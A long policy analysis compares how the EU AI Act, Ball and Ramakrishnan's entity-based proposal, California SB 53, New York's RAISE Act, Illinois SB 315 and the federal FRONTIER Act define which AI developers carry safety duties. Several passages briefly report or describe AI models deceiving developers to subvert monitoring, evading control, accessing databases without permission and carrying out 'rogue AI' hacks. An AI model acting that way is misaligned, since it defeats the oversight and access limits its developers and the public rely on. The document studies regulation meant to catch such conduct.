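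Compute measures the size of a modification better than its danger. Fine-tuning a model to ignore its safety training, for example, can take a tiny fraction of the original compute. The Commission argues that large modifications should carry top-tier duties because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how they will change the risk. This implies that the original provider should anticipate smaller modifications in its own risk assessment. That division of work is reasonable when the provider controls access to the model, but the provider of an open-weight model can do little about a dangerous modification after release.

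### The dispute over 10^25

When the Act was new, few companies could train a model that reached its threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training a model at that level cost tens of millions of euros, and said only "a handful of companies" made top-tier models. By May 2026, CSIS counted about eighteen models above the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that tens of models were likely to pass it in the following months. These counts are approximate because many developers don't publish their training compute.

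By then, France and Germany had been pushing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, also supported revising the threshold and having a mechanism for rebuttal. Article 52 already lets providers rebut the presumption, but only in exceptional cases, and they bear the burden of proof.

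The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which amends details of a law without new legislation. Article 51 requires it to do so "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art. The Commission could also add thresholds alongside the compute figure, according to a Commission Q&A. In July 2025 it planned to brief member states that September, and it preferred to keep the issue separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital rules. By April 2026 it had still not committed to an update, Bertuzzi wrote. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review", and the 27 July 2026 version of Article 51 still gave 10^25. Neither page mentions a delegated act that changes it.

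The case for raising the threshold rests partly on the Act's own definition. The top tier is for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the European Commission accepts that this level is not fixed. Some models are now trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, so a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP used less than a ninth of their compute and may be far from the frontier. Its provider must still assess systemic risks and report to the AI Office, or gather evidence that it should not have to. This work burdens small companies more than large ones, and the Office's few evaluators must divide their time among more models.

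But a model doesn't become less dangerous because a better one exists. The models now crossing the threshold are also more capable than those that crossed it in 2023, because training methods have improved. If training efficiency triples each year, the slowest rate among Barnett's estimates, 10^25 FLOP in 2026 would achieve what took about 2.7 × 10^26 in 2023. A model that looks ordinary today may therefore be far more capable than those negotiators had in mind when they chose the threshold. Raising it to 10^26, the figure in most US measures, would remove around fifteen of the eighteen models in CSIS's count from the top tier, regardless of their capabilities.

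The Commission could keep the threshold and make rebuttal easier, or raise the threshold and designate dangerous models below it. Easier rebuttal looks safer because the provider, which knows the model best, would have to produce the evidence, and its duties would continue until the Commission decided. If the threshold were raised, a 36-person unit would have to find the dangerous models below it, and their providers would have no top-tier duties until it did. Even with easier rebuttal, though, providers of harmless models would still have paperwork, and possibly months of top-tier duties, before their models left the top tier.

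Both options depend on how a model compares with the frontier, not directly on whether it is dangerous. A provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model lags behind the frontier, even if the model can do something that was alarming when the leading models first did it. To designate a model, the Commission must find that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A cheap model that acquires a dangerous capability two years after the leaders may not meet that test unless it is very widely used. The Commission could add benchmarks for particular dangers through a delegated act, but it is unclear how far those benchmarks could apply to models behind the frontier as long as the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with it.

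## The proposal to regulate large developers instead of models

In July 2025 Dean Ball, a policy writer, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, proposed drawing the regulatory line between companies instead of between models, as the disputed 10^25 FLOP threshold does. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, they argue that a law on frontier AI should cover a developer because of the scale of its AI research, whatever models that research produces. They call this entity-based regulation. They intend it for the companies at the frontier, which they estimate number five to ten in the United States. They leave aside narrow systems such as image classifiers.

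### The objection to rules based on use

Supporters of use triggers say these leave developers free to experiment, because the duties fall on whoever uses a system. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the duties harm developers too. A business that must write a risk plan and an impact assessment for each use of AI may buy less of it, which shrinks the market for new models. Under HB 1709, the Texas bill, users would also have had to answer technical questions that even AI researchers might find hard. Companies willing to comply would probably have moved decisions about AI to senior management. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that would slow adoption, citing the researcher Jeffrey Ding's argument that general-purpose technologies bring benefits when people throughout an economy try them out.

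This part of the case rests largely on one bill that never passed, so the costs it describes are predicted rather than measured. One example is also weak. The small firm that advertises a job on social media would probably have had no duties under the bill, because Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves say it exempted businesses that the federal Small Business Administration counts as small. A larger employer could have had the problem they describe.

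Ball and Ramakrishnan argue more convincingly that legislators cannot list in advance the dangerous uses of a technology this general. But that isn't an argument against rules for something like a hospital triage tool, where the use is known and the harm depends on that use. They accept that some rules based on use may be justified.

### The objection to rules based on models

The proposal's main evidence against model triggers is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047. OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering, whereas many people had expected the next frontier model to be a much larger one. A far smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly used less training compute than the bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. By mid-2025, industry observers estimated that post-training made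 up 10 to 20 percent of a model's training compute, up from about 1 percent.

A product may also combine several models with other software. Suppose a developer has a highly capable agent that lacks information from unpublished research on pathogens, and a much weaker model that has it. Each might pass a safety assessment on its own, but together they could help someone make a weapon. A system might also run hundreds of small models in parallel, none of them above the threshold.

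Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a law must define what counts as a new model, which is hard because developers constantly fine-tune and recombine old ones. Automated research makes this harder. If a model above the threshold discovers a better architecture, and its developer uses that architecture to train a second model below the threshold, the law has to settle whether the second one counts. They expect US states to answer such questions differently, so a model could be in the top tier in one state but not in another.

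They don't claim these questions are unanswerable, and the European Commission answered several of them in its guidelines that same month. But its answers are intricate and leave gaps, such as the one for distilled models. The EU's experience supports the milder form of the objection, that a compute rule can work but needs constant technical upkeep.

### Why company-wide practices matter

Rules about models would miss dangers that don't come from the features of any particular model. A foreign government might steal a training method that a developer guarded badly, or an employee might sabotage the systems that a company relies on for safety. A developer might quietly abolish the internal committee that was supposed to prevent such things.

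Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking than drug making. US regulators approve drugs one by one, because a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. They supervise many financial firms as a whole, because a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. Similarly, AI developers keep changing their models after release, attackers keep finding new ways around the safeguards, and a fault in one model can spread if the company uses it to build or monitor others.

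The comparison works best for models that developers run on their own servers. Open-weight models are closer to the drug, because their developers have little control over the copies.

Developers' internal use of their own models strengthens the case for supervising companies. A developer might use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets, write its successor's code or watch for intruders, and a law that applies only when a model reaches the market would take effect too late to cover these uses. The EU largely leaves internal use before release to its voluntary Code of Practice. A test based on company size can impose duties before a developer has any product.

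Ball also gives a constitutional reason for preferring rules on companies. In June 2026 remarks quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Ball expects the First Amendment's protection of free speech to limit what the US government can do about language models, but thinks rules on companies could survive. Some of those rules might still be open to challenge, because requiring a company to publish a safety framework also compels it to speak.

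### The spending trigger and the duties

The sample clause in the Carnegie paper covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The total includes only work towards models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, with reasoning comparable to or better than a typical human's. A car maker that spends heavily on software to inspect paintwork would not be covered.

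Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the figure as an illustration. A legislature could instead count only spending on compute, or regulate an entire company once it has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. They think the second option could be a sensible intermediate step. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that combine compute with company size.

The paper does not settle on specific duties. The lightest version would require a company to report regularly on any dangerous capabilities it had found, and separately before a major decision such as a release or a new form of training. Nobody would have to decide whether the result was a "new model". Stricter versions might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest would require licences and constant inspection, as for nuclear power plants.

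Later in 2025 Ball chose $1 billion from this range in a draft federal law, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*. The draft counts spending over 36 months, so a developer would reach that figure by spending about $333 million a year. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework that states, among other things, when they would stop training or release, how they protect unreleased weights and how they handle risks from internal use.

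The draft uses a separate test to decide which developers must publish a description of how their models are supposed to behave. This duty would apply to developers with at least 25 million monthly US users, if minors might foreseeably use their products, and to developers of language models made mainly for children. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, the newsletter post in which Ball presented the draft, illustrates the split with two companies. Character.AI makes popular companion chatbots but probably spends too little on research to need a safety framework. Safe Superintelligence spends heavily on research and plans to release nothing until it has built "superintelligence", so it would need a framework but not a description of model behavior.

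Ball soon concluded that publication was not enough. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, from February 2026, compares publication alone to a world in which companies must publish their accounts but nobody audits them. Ball proposed that private bodies check whether developers do what their frameworks promise. By June, Ball wanted the government to certify these auditors, according to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*. The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* reports that Ball has since joined the company to build a policy team. These rules would cover OpenAI, though Ball proposed their core before taking the job.

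### How well a company-size test works

A spending threshold is easy to check. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect the list of companies at the frontier to change more slowly than the models do, so a spending threshold may need revising less often than a compute threshold.

A spending threshold would still need some revision as spending rises across the industry. If a company spends $300 million on AI research this year and its spending grows at the rate Epoch AI estimates for frontier training costs, it will pass $1 billion next year without gaining on the leaders. More fundamentally, Caputo (2025) argues that regulators could focus on a few large companies because progress came from ever larger pre-training runs, and that there are growing signs this is changing. If cheaper methods let smaller companies reach the frontier, a spending test will miss some of them, just as a compute test would.

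Which developers are covered also depends on what the threshold measures. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI start-ups, prefers thresholds based on revenue to ones based on compute or training cost. A revenue test would exempt a start-up that rents a lot of computing power, but it would also exempt Safe Superintelligence. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that sorts developers into three sizes, has a similar gap. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with both high revenue and high spending, and King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that a company could spend well over $10 billion before it earned anything. A test based on research spending alone avoids this gap.

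A company might try to avoid the rules by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already deal with this tactic in banking and labour law, and that it would be hard to hide among so few companies. Ball's draft adds up the spending of companies under common control, and a stake as small as 25 percent can count as control.

The harder accounting question is what counts as research. The draft includes spending "predominantly attributable" to frontier research, but a developer may use the same chips to train models and to serve customers. If 45 percent of a cluster's work is research, it is unclear whether any of the cluster's cost counts. This would hardly matter for a company that spends $20 billion, but one near the threshold would have some room to choose whether to include the cost.

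The draft's timing is a weakness. A newly covered company would have 120 days to publish its framework after its audited accounts first showed enough spending, so a fast-growing company could train and release a model before it had to publish one. The Carnegie clause would apply sooner because it includes planned spending, but the regulator would have to rely on the company's own plans.

### What happens below the threshold

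A test based only on spending places no duties on a small firm with a dangerous model, or on an anonymous group that has modified one. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this, and accept that entity-based regulation may not be adequate if dangerous capabilities spread widely. They admit that "we do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate the models behind the frontier. But they maintain that the largest developers would still need special rules, because new kinds of risk would keep appearing there.

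They consider a second set of company rules for developers behind the frontier, but doubt that the number of such developers would stay small enough to supervise. Strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close cooperation between countries. They instead endorse investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly using frontier models.

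In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ball called frontier labs "the thing you can actually govern". Ball hoped that their safety practices would spread to enough other developers that society could withstand the irresponsible ones. Lawsuits and insurance would push companies to be careful, and cloud providers would check their customers as banks do. These measures are weakest against the cases the spending test misses. A small firm may be unable to pay for the harm it causes, victims can't easily sue a group they can't identify, and a cloud provider never sees a model that someone runs on their own machines.

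Ball's draft might even have made the gap harder to fill. For three years, it would have barred states from placing new duties on AI developers in four areas, including disclosure, which covered safety assessments. A state that wanted small developers to publish their test results would probably have had to wait.

### Turning the proposal into two tiers

The spending test defines only the top tier. A two-tier scheme would also need at least a baseline for smaller developers of general-purpose models, perhaps no more than basic documentation and incident reports, and a capability trigger that adds duties when a model proves dangerous, whoever made it. Without the trigger, a small firm whose model could help someone make a weapon would only have to meet the baseline.

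The scheme would also need a rule for leaving the top tier. Suppose a company spends $1.2 billion on research in 2027 and $300 million in each later year. It would leave the top tier at the start of 2029 under the Carnegie clause, or in late 2030 under Ball's 36-month count. In both cases, its duties could end while millions of people were still using the model it built in 2027, so the company should probably keep some of those duties for as long as it offers that model.

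These additions bring back some of the problems that Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to avoid. A capability trigger needs a definition of dangerous capability and a way to decide which small developers must test for it, and the obvious first filter is training compute. Some questions about models remain even in the top tier, where Ball's draft requires each company to state which models its framework covers and how it decides when a modified model needs new tests. This is more flexible than a statutory definition, but it lets the company define its own duties.

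The two-tier version still has an advantage over a scheme that relies only on model triggers. Mistakes about compute or capability would no longer affect whether the largest developers had duties, and a small developer that crossed the compute filter by accident would face only a test. The top tier could also make the capability trigger easier to write. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that nobody yet knows which properties of a model are dangerous or how to measure them. But large developers will probably encounter most dangerous capabilities first, and their reports could give regulators a specific capability to test for in cheaper models. Regulators would have to write that test before a smaller developer published the weights of a model with the same capability.

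## California, New York and Illinois: compute and company size together

Three US states base AI developers' duties on both training compute and company revenue. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed its design closely. Each law applies only to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. These developers have a short list of duties, and a much longer one if their annual revenue also exceeds $500 million. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, describes the three laws as oversight built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of them requires a regulator to approve a model before release.

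Under all three laws, a company's revenue matters only if one of its models passes the compute threshold. A company with $50 billion in revenue whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train has no duties, while a start-up with $100 million in revenue and a model of 2 × 10^26 FLOP has the lighter set. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test could have covered the first company. California's lawmakers also narrowed the top tier while working on the bill, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis (2025).

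### What counts towards 10^26 FLOP

SB 53, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, concerns foundation models, which are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model. For example, a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations passes the threshold if its developer later uses another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning.

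The law doesn't address several questions that the European Commission's guidelines answer, such as whether to count failed runs or the compute used to generate training data. It doesn't mention distillation either. On a plain reading, if a small model is trained from scratch to imitate a larger one, only the compute used to train the small model counts.

Companies that modify someone else's model will rarely become frontier developers. California's definition covers a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. A start-up that uses 10^24 FLOP to fine-tune an open-weight frontier model is probably outside it, even though the finished model took more than 10^26 FLOP to train in total. To be covered, the start-up would apparently have to use the full 10^26 FLOP itself. The EU's limit for companies that modify a model is lower, at a third of the compute used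 to train the original.

### What California requires

A frontier developer below the revenue line has fairly light duties. When it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. The report gives the developer's website and contact details, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. None of these items concerns safety testing, and many would appear in an ordinary product announcement.

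The developer also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, though the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

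- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A developer above the revenue line must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies if so, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased weights. It must also cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with the reasons for the change.

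The legislature acknowledged that the biggest developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to violate its own framework. But the law sets no minimum level of safety, and a company that no longer wants to keep a commitment can change the framework and explain why.

Large developers' transparency reports must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from the new model, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, these developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use. The state therefore learns something about models the public has never seen, but only from the company's own summary. In published documents, developers can redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security.

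Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must file **incident reports** with the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident". If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. The only kind of incident that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, and it counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

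A frontier developer may not punish or silence employees who tell the authorities or a responsible manager about a violation of the law or a serious danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

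These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility this way. An engineer who happens to notice a danger in another team's model would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact.

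The maximum civil penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, that is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Under the EU AI Act, a company with a turnover of €500 million could be fined €15 million. SB 53 provides civil penalties only for large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it. Its employees can still sue over retaliation.

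### How New York and Illinois differ

The RAISE Act that New York's governor signed in December 2025 was stricter than the version that will take effect. The original applied to developers that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute. It also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, according to Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026). The governor had negotiated an amendment, which became law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment removed the ban on risky releases. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes how it also replaced much of the text with California's and adopted California's definition of the models covered.

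The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, covers frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. It exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining, or having reason to believe, that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. Both states use the same narrow definition of an incident, so New York receives reports of the same events sooner. The law contains no whistleblower protections.

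New York gives its regulator more resources and authority than California does. A large developer must file a statement of its owners, addresses and contacts with a new office in the Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. It must renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The office publishes a list of the large developers that have filed, which will show outsiders which companies accept that they are in the top tier. It can also make rules and may consider new reporting or publication requirements, so duties could grow without another vote in the legislature.

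Illinois's law, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, is the first in any state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California's legislators added mandatory outside audits to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed them before the final vote. CSIS found that New York's audit requirement had also met fierce opposition.

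Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. The developer must give the auditor access to the unredacted documents and anything else it reasonably needs, but can require the auditor to read the documents on the premises and take no copies. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

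The audit checks whether a company follows its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. It also covers only the law's section on frameworks and transparency, so it need not examine whether the company reported its incidents.

Illinois's law otherwise mostly combines the other two. It has New York's 72-hour deadline, a similar filing requirement with annual renewal, and California's protections for safety staff. It also amends the state's general whistleblower law to protect any employee who reports a violation of the act in good faith, including the engineer whom California's special protections leave out.

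| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Duties above 10^26 FLOP | Basic transparency report; no misleading statements on risk; incident reports; whistleblower protection | Same, without whistleblower protection | Same as California, with wider whistleblower protection |
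| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| Extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework; published risk summaries; reports on internal use; anonymous internal channel | Safety framework; published risk summaries; reports on internal use; filing every two years and fees | California's duties, plus yearly audit, yearly filing and fees |
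| Maximum penalty, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York and Illinois can also charge $1,000 for each day that a required filing is missing. In both states, the penalty applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without the filing, but neither law defines that term.

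### How developers and models change tier

A developer enters the lower tier when it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 FLOP. Its revenue in the previous calendar year determines whether it moves to the upper tier. A company with a frontier model that earns $300 million in 2026 and $700 million in 2027 would have the basic duties until the end of 2027 and become a large developer on 1 January 2028. California and New York give it no grace period to write a framework, so a company growing this fast would need to start before its accounts for the year were complete. Illinois allows 90 days before the company must hire its first auditor.

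The revenue test counts all gross revenue of the company and its affiliates, not only revenue from AI. A small laboratory bought by a large retailer could therefore become a large developer without selling anything itself. A company whose revenue falls to $450 million leaves the top tier the following January. It is then no longer required to have a framework and no longer risks a fine for later failures, even if its models are as widely used as before.

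A frontier model released in 2026 will still count as one in 2030 unless a legislature changes the definition. The compute spent on a model never falls, and no law has a procedure for showing that an old or harmless model should no longer count. In practice this adds little work for the developer, because a new transparency report is due only when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The developer must keep reporting incidents for as long as the model causes them.

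California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend whether to change them. It must consider federal and international thresholds, whether a company can tell in advance that the law will apply to it, and whether an outsider can check this. Only the legislature can change the definitions. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust them, according to the California State Assembly. New York and Illinois only ask their agencies to include any recommended amendments in annual reports, starting in 2028 and 2029 respectively.

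Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, which prefers SB 53 to the vetoed SB 1047, says SB 53's value will depend partly on whether the state keeps updating "frontier" as more capable firms enter the market. The wording of the review favors a higher threshold, because the department is supposed to keep the definition on models "at the frontier" and so has a reason to recommend dropping models that fall behind the leaders.

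Growth in training compute will make the question urgent. In May 2026, CSIS placed about fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year. If the developers of those models increased their compute at that rate, every model trained with at least 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP would have a successor above the 10^26 threshold by May 2027, and the rest would by May 2028. By May 2030, a developer that had trained with only 7 × 10^23 FLOP in 2026 could pass the threshold. Smaller developers may not keep pace with the leaders, so this is only a rough guide to how quickly the tier could fill. Chips are also getting cheaper, which would make compute grow faster than spending.

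Most of the newcomers would have only the basic duties unless they also earned more than $500 million. The revenue threshold therefore keeps the top tier small even as more companies cross the compute threshold. Companies below the revenue threshold don't have to assess dangers, whatever their models can do.

### The first year of SB 53

California has little official evidence yet. The state's first anonymised summaries of incident and whistleblower reports aren't due until 1 January 2027, and the reports themselves are exempt from public records requests. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, November 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, is mainly a guide to carrying out SB 53. It argues that the law lets companies design their own safety practices and lets government check their claims, so that later laws can be based on better evidence.

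Ziosi and colleagues think California's early choices, including how detailed frameworks must be and how officials sort through incident reports, will matter for years. They observe that in the year since the law passed, models have exploited unknown software flaws and accessed outside databases without permission, risks that had previously been hypothetical. They want the state to build its evaluation capacity, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

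People disagree about how well California can verify compliance with SB 53. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, and that enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law's text largely supports this objection. The Office of Emergency Services can review the reports companies send, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a company or test a model.

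California's SB 53 did not cover what Pho describes as the first hacks by rogue AI, including one involving OpenAI (*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake. The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain it. A break-in that injures nobody and falls short of a catastrophe must be reported only if the model also deceived its developer in the way the law describes. A shorter reporting deadline like New York's would not have helped.

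The other episode concerned the duty to publish. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released new models without the risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the allegation is right, OpenAI may have broken its own framework, omitted required summaries from its transparency reports, or both. Making the commitments public and binding had some value, because an outside group could compare them with what the company released. But the group can't bring a case itself, and the penalty for each violation would be at most $1 million.

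California has since adopted laws that the governor's office describes as the country's first standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The laws set up a system for certifying auditors, with a full registry due by 1 January 2029, but de Boer points out in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* that they don't yet require an audit of any model. Illinois's audits will begin a year before that registry is due.

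### What binds a model below 10^26 FLOP

The three laws impose no binding duties on a developer that has never passed 10^26 FLOP. California and Illinois "encourage" but don't require frontier developers to report incidents involving smaller models. New York's law doesn't mention them. Even a large frontier developer can leave its smaller models out of its framework, including a distilled model nearly as capable as one the framework covers.

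The one binding exception is in California's whistleblower rules, which refer to foundation models in general. If a safety employee at a frontier developer warns the Attorney General that one of the company's smaller models could help someone make a weapon, the company may not retaliate. SB 53 does not protect an employee who gives the same warning at a company with no frontier model. A separate California law requires developers of generative AI systems offered to the public to post documentation about their training data, whatever the model's size, but readers can learn little from it about what a model can do.

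California's legislators deliberately postponed regulating other models. An earlier version of SB 53 had included models below the compute threshold, according to the California State Assembly, but the final version dropped them. According to the act's findings, models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The law gives the state no way to learn when that time has come, because it doesn't require anyone to test those models or report what they do.

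## The FRONTIER Act: three sizes of developer

On 23 July 2026, a bipartisan group in the US House of Representatives introduced H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, which would replace much of the three state laws with a federal scheme. It uses the same 10^26 FLOP threshold but sorts developers into three sizes instead of two. The largest would have to let a licensed outside body judge whether their safety practices are good enough, which none of the state laws requires.

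The bill grew out of a much longer discussion draft, the House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released for comment in June. The draft proposed that federal law preempt, or override, state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing this, King writes. Seven weeks later, the sponsors introduced the part on frontier AI as a separate bill with narrower preemption. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who had called the draft "net-negative as written", called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

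The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees, where it remained in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one cosponsor wanted a committee vote in September. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the cosponsor also wanted new wording on containing models. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The FRONTIER Act appears to have remained in committee in early December, while OpenAI, Anthropic and ARI promoted rival drafts. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

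### The three tiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House of Representatives bill, defines a frontier developer as a company that trains, or starts to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The two higher tiers depend on the revenue and AI spending of the company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months. A company must meet both thresholds to move up, and each tier adds to the duties of the one below.

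| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Transparency report for each new or substantially modified model; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework; yearly compliance audit; registration and fees; reports on risks from internal use |
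| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

AI spending includes development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation. This definition is broader than the one in Ball's draft, which counted only frontier research. A car maker's spending on paint-inspection software would count towards the total, but only if the company had also trained a frontier model.

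These tests sort companies differently from California's. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending has only basic duties in California but would need a safety framework under the bill. A retailer that earns $10 billion a year and spends $300 million on AI to train one frontier model needs a framework in California but would not under the bill. King wants the highest tier to cover any company that passes either figure, so that it includes companies that spend heavily before they earn anything.

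A frontier developer in the lowest tier must publish a transparency report when it releases a model, covering details such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. The report must also include any assessments of catastrophic risk made under the developer's safety framework. But a developer in this tier is not required to have a framework, so it may have no assessments to include.

Incident reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The deadlines, 72 hours or 24 in an emergency, match New York's. Theft of a frontier model's weights or loss of control over the model would count as an incident even if nobody is hurt, unlike under California's SB 53. This broader definition might cover some of the hacks by AI that SB 53 missed, although the FRONTIER Act doesn't define loss of control.

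A large developer's framework must cover mostly the same topics as in California, but the Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for it. The bill has no whistleblower protections.

### Checking compliance and judging adequacy

Large and very large developers must hire an auditor every year to check that they follow their own frameworks. Very large developers must also hire an independent verification organization to judge whether their frameworks and other safety practices are adequate.

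Suppose a framework commits a developer to ask each new model 100 questions about making pathogens, and to add safeguards if the model answers more than 60 correctly. The auditor checks that the developer ran the test, recorded the score honestly and followed the rule. If a model scores 52, the developer has complied without adding safeguards. The verifier has to judge whether the questions test for the help a real attacker would need, and whether a model that scores 52 could already be dangerous. King compares the two jobs to marking an essay, where a marker can see at a glance whether the student answered the question but has to work to judge the argument.

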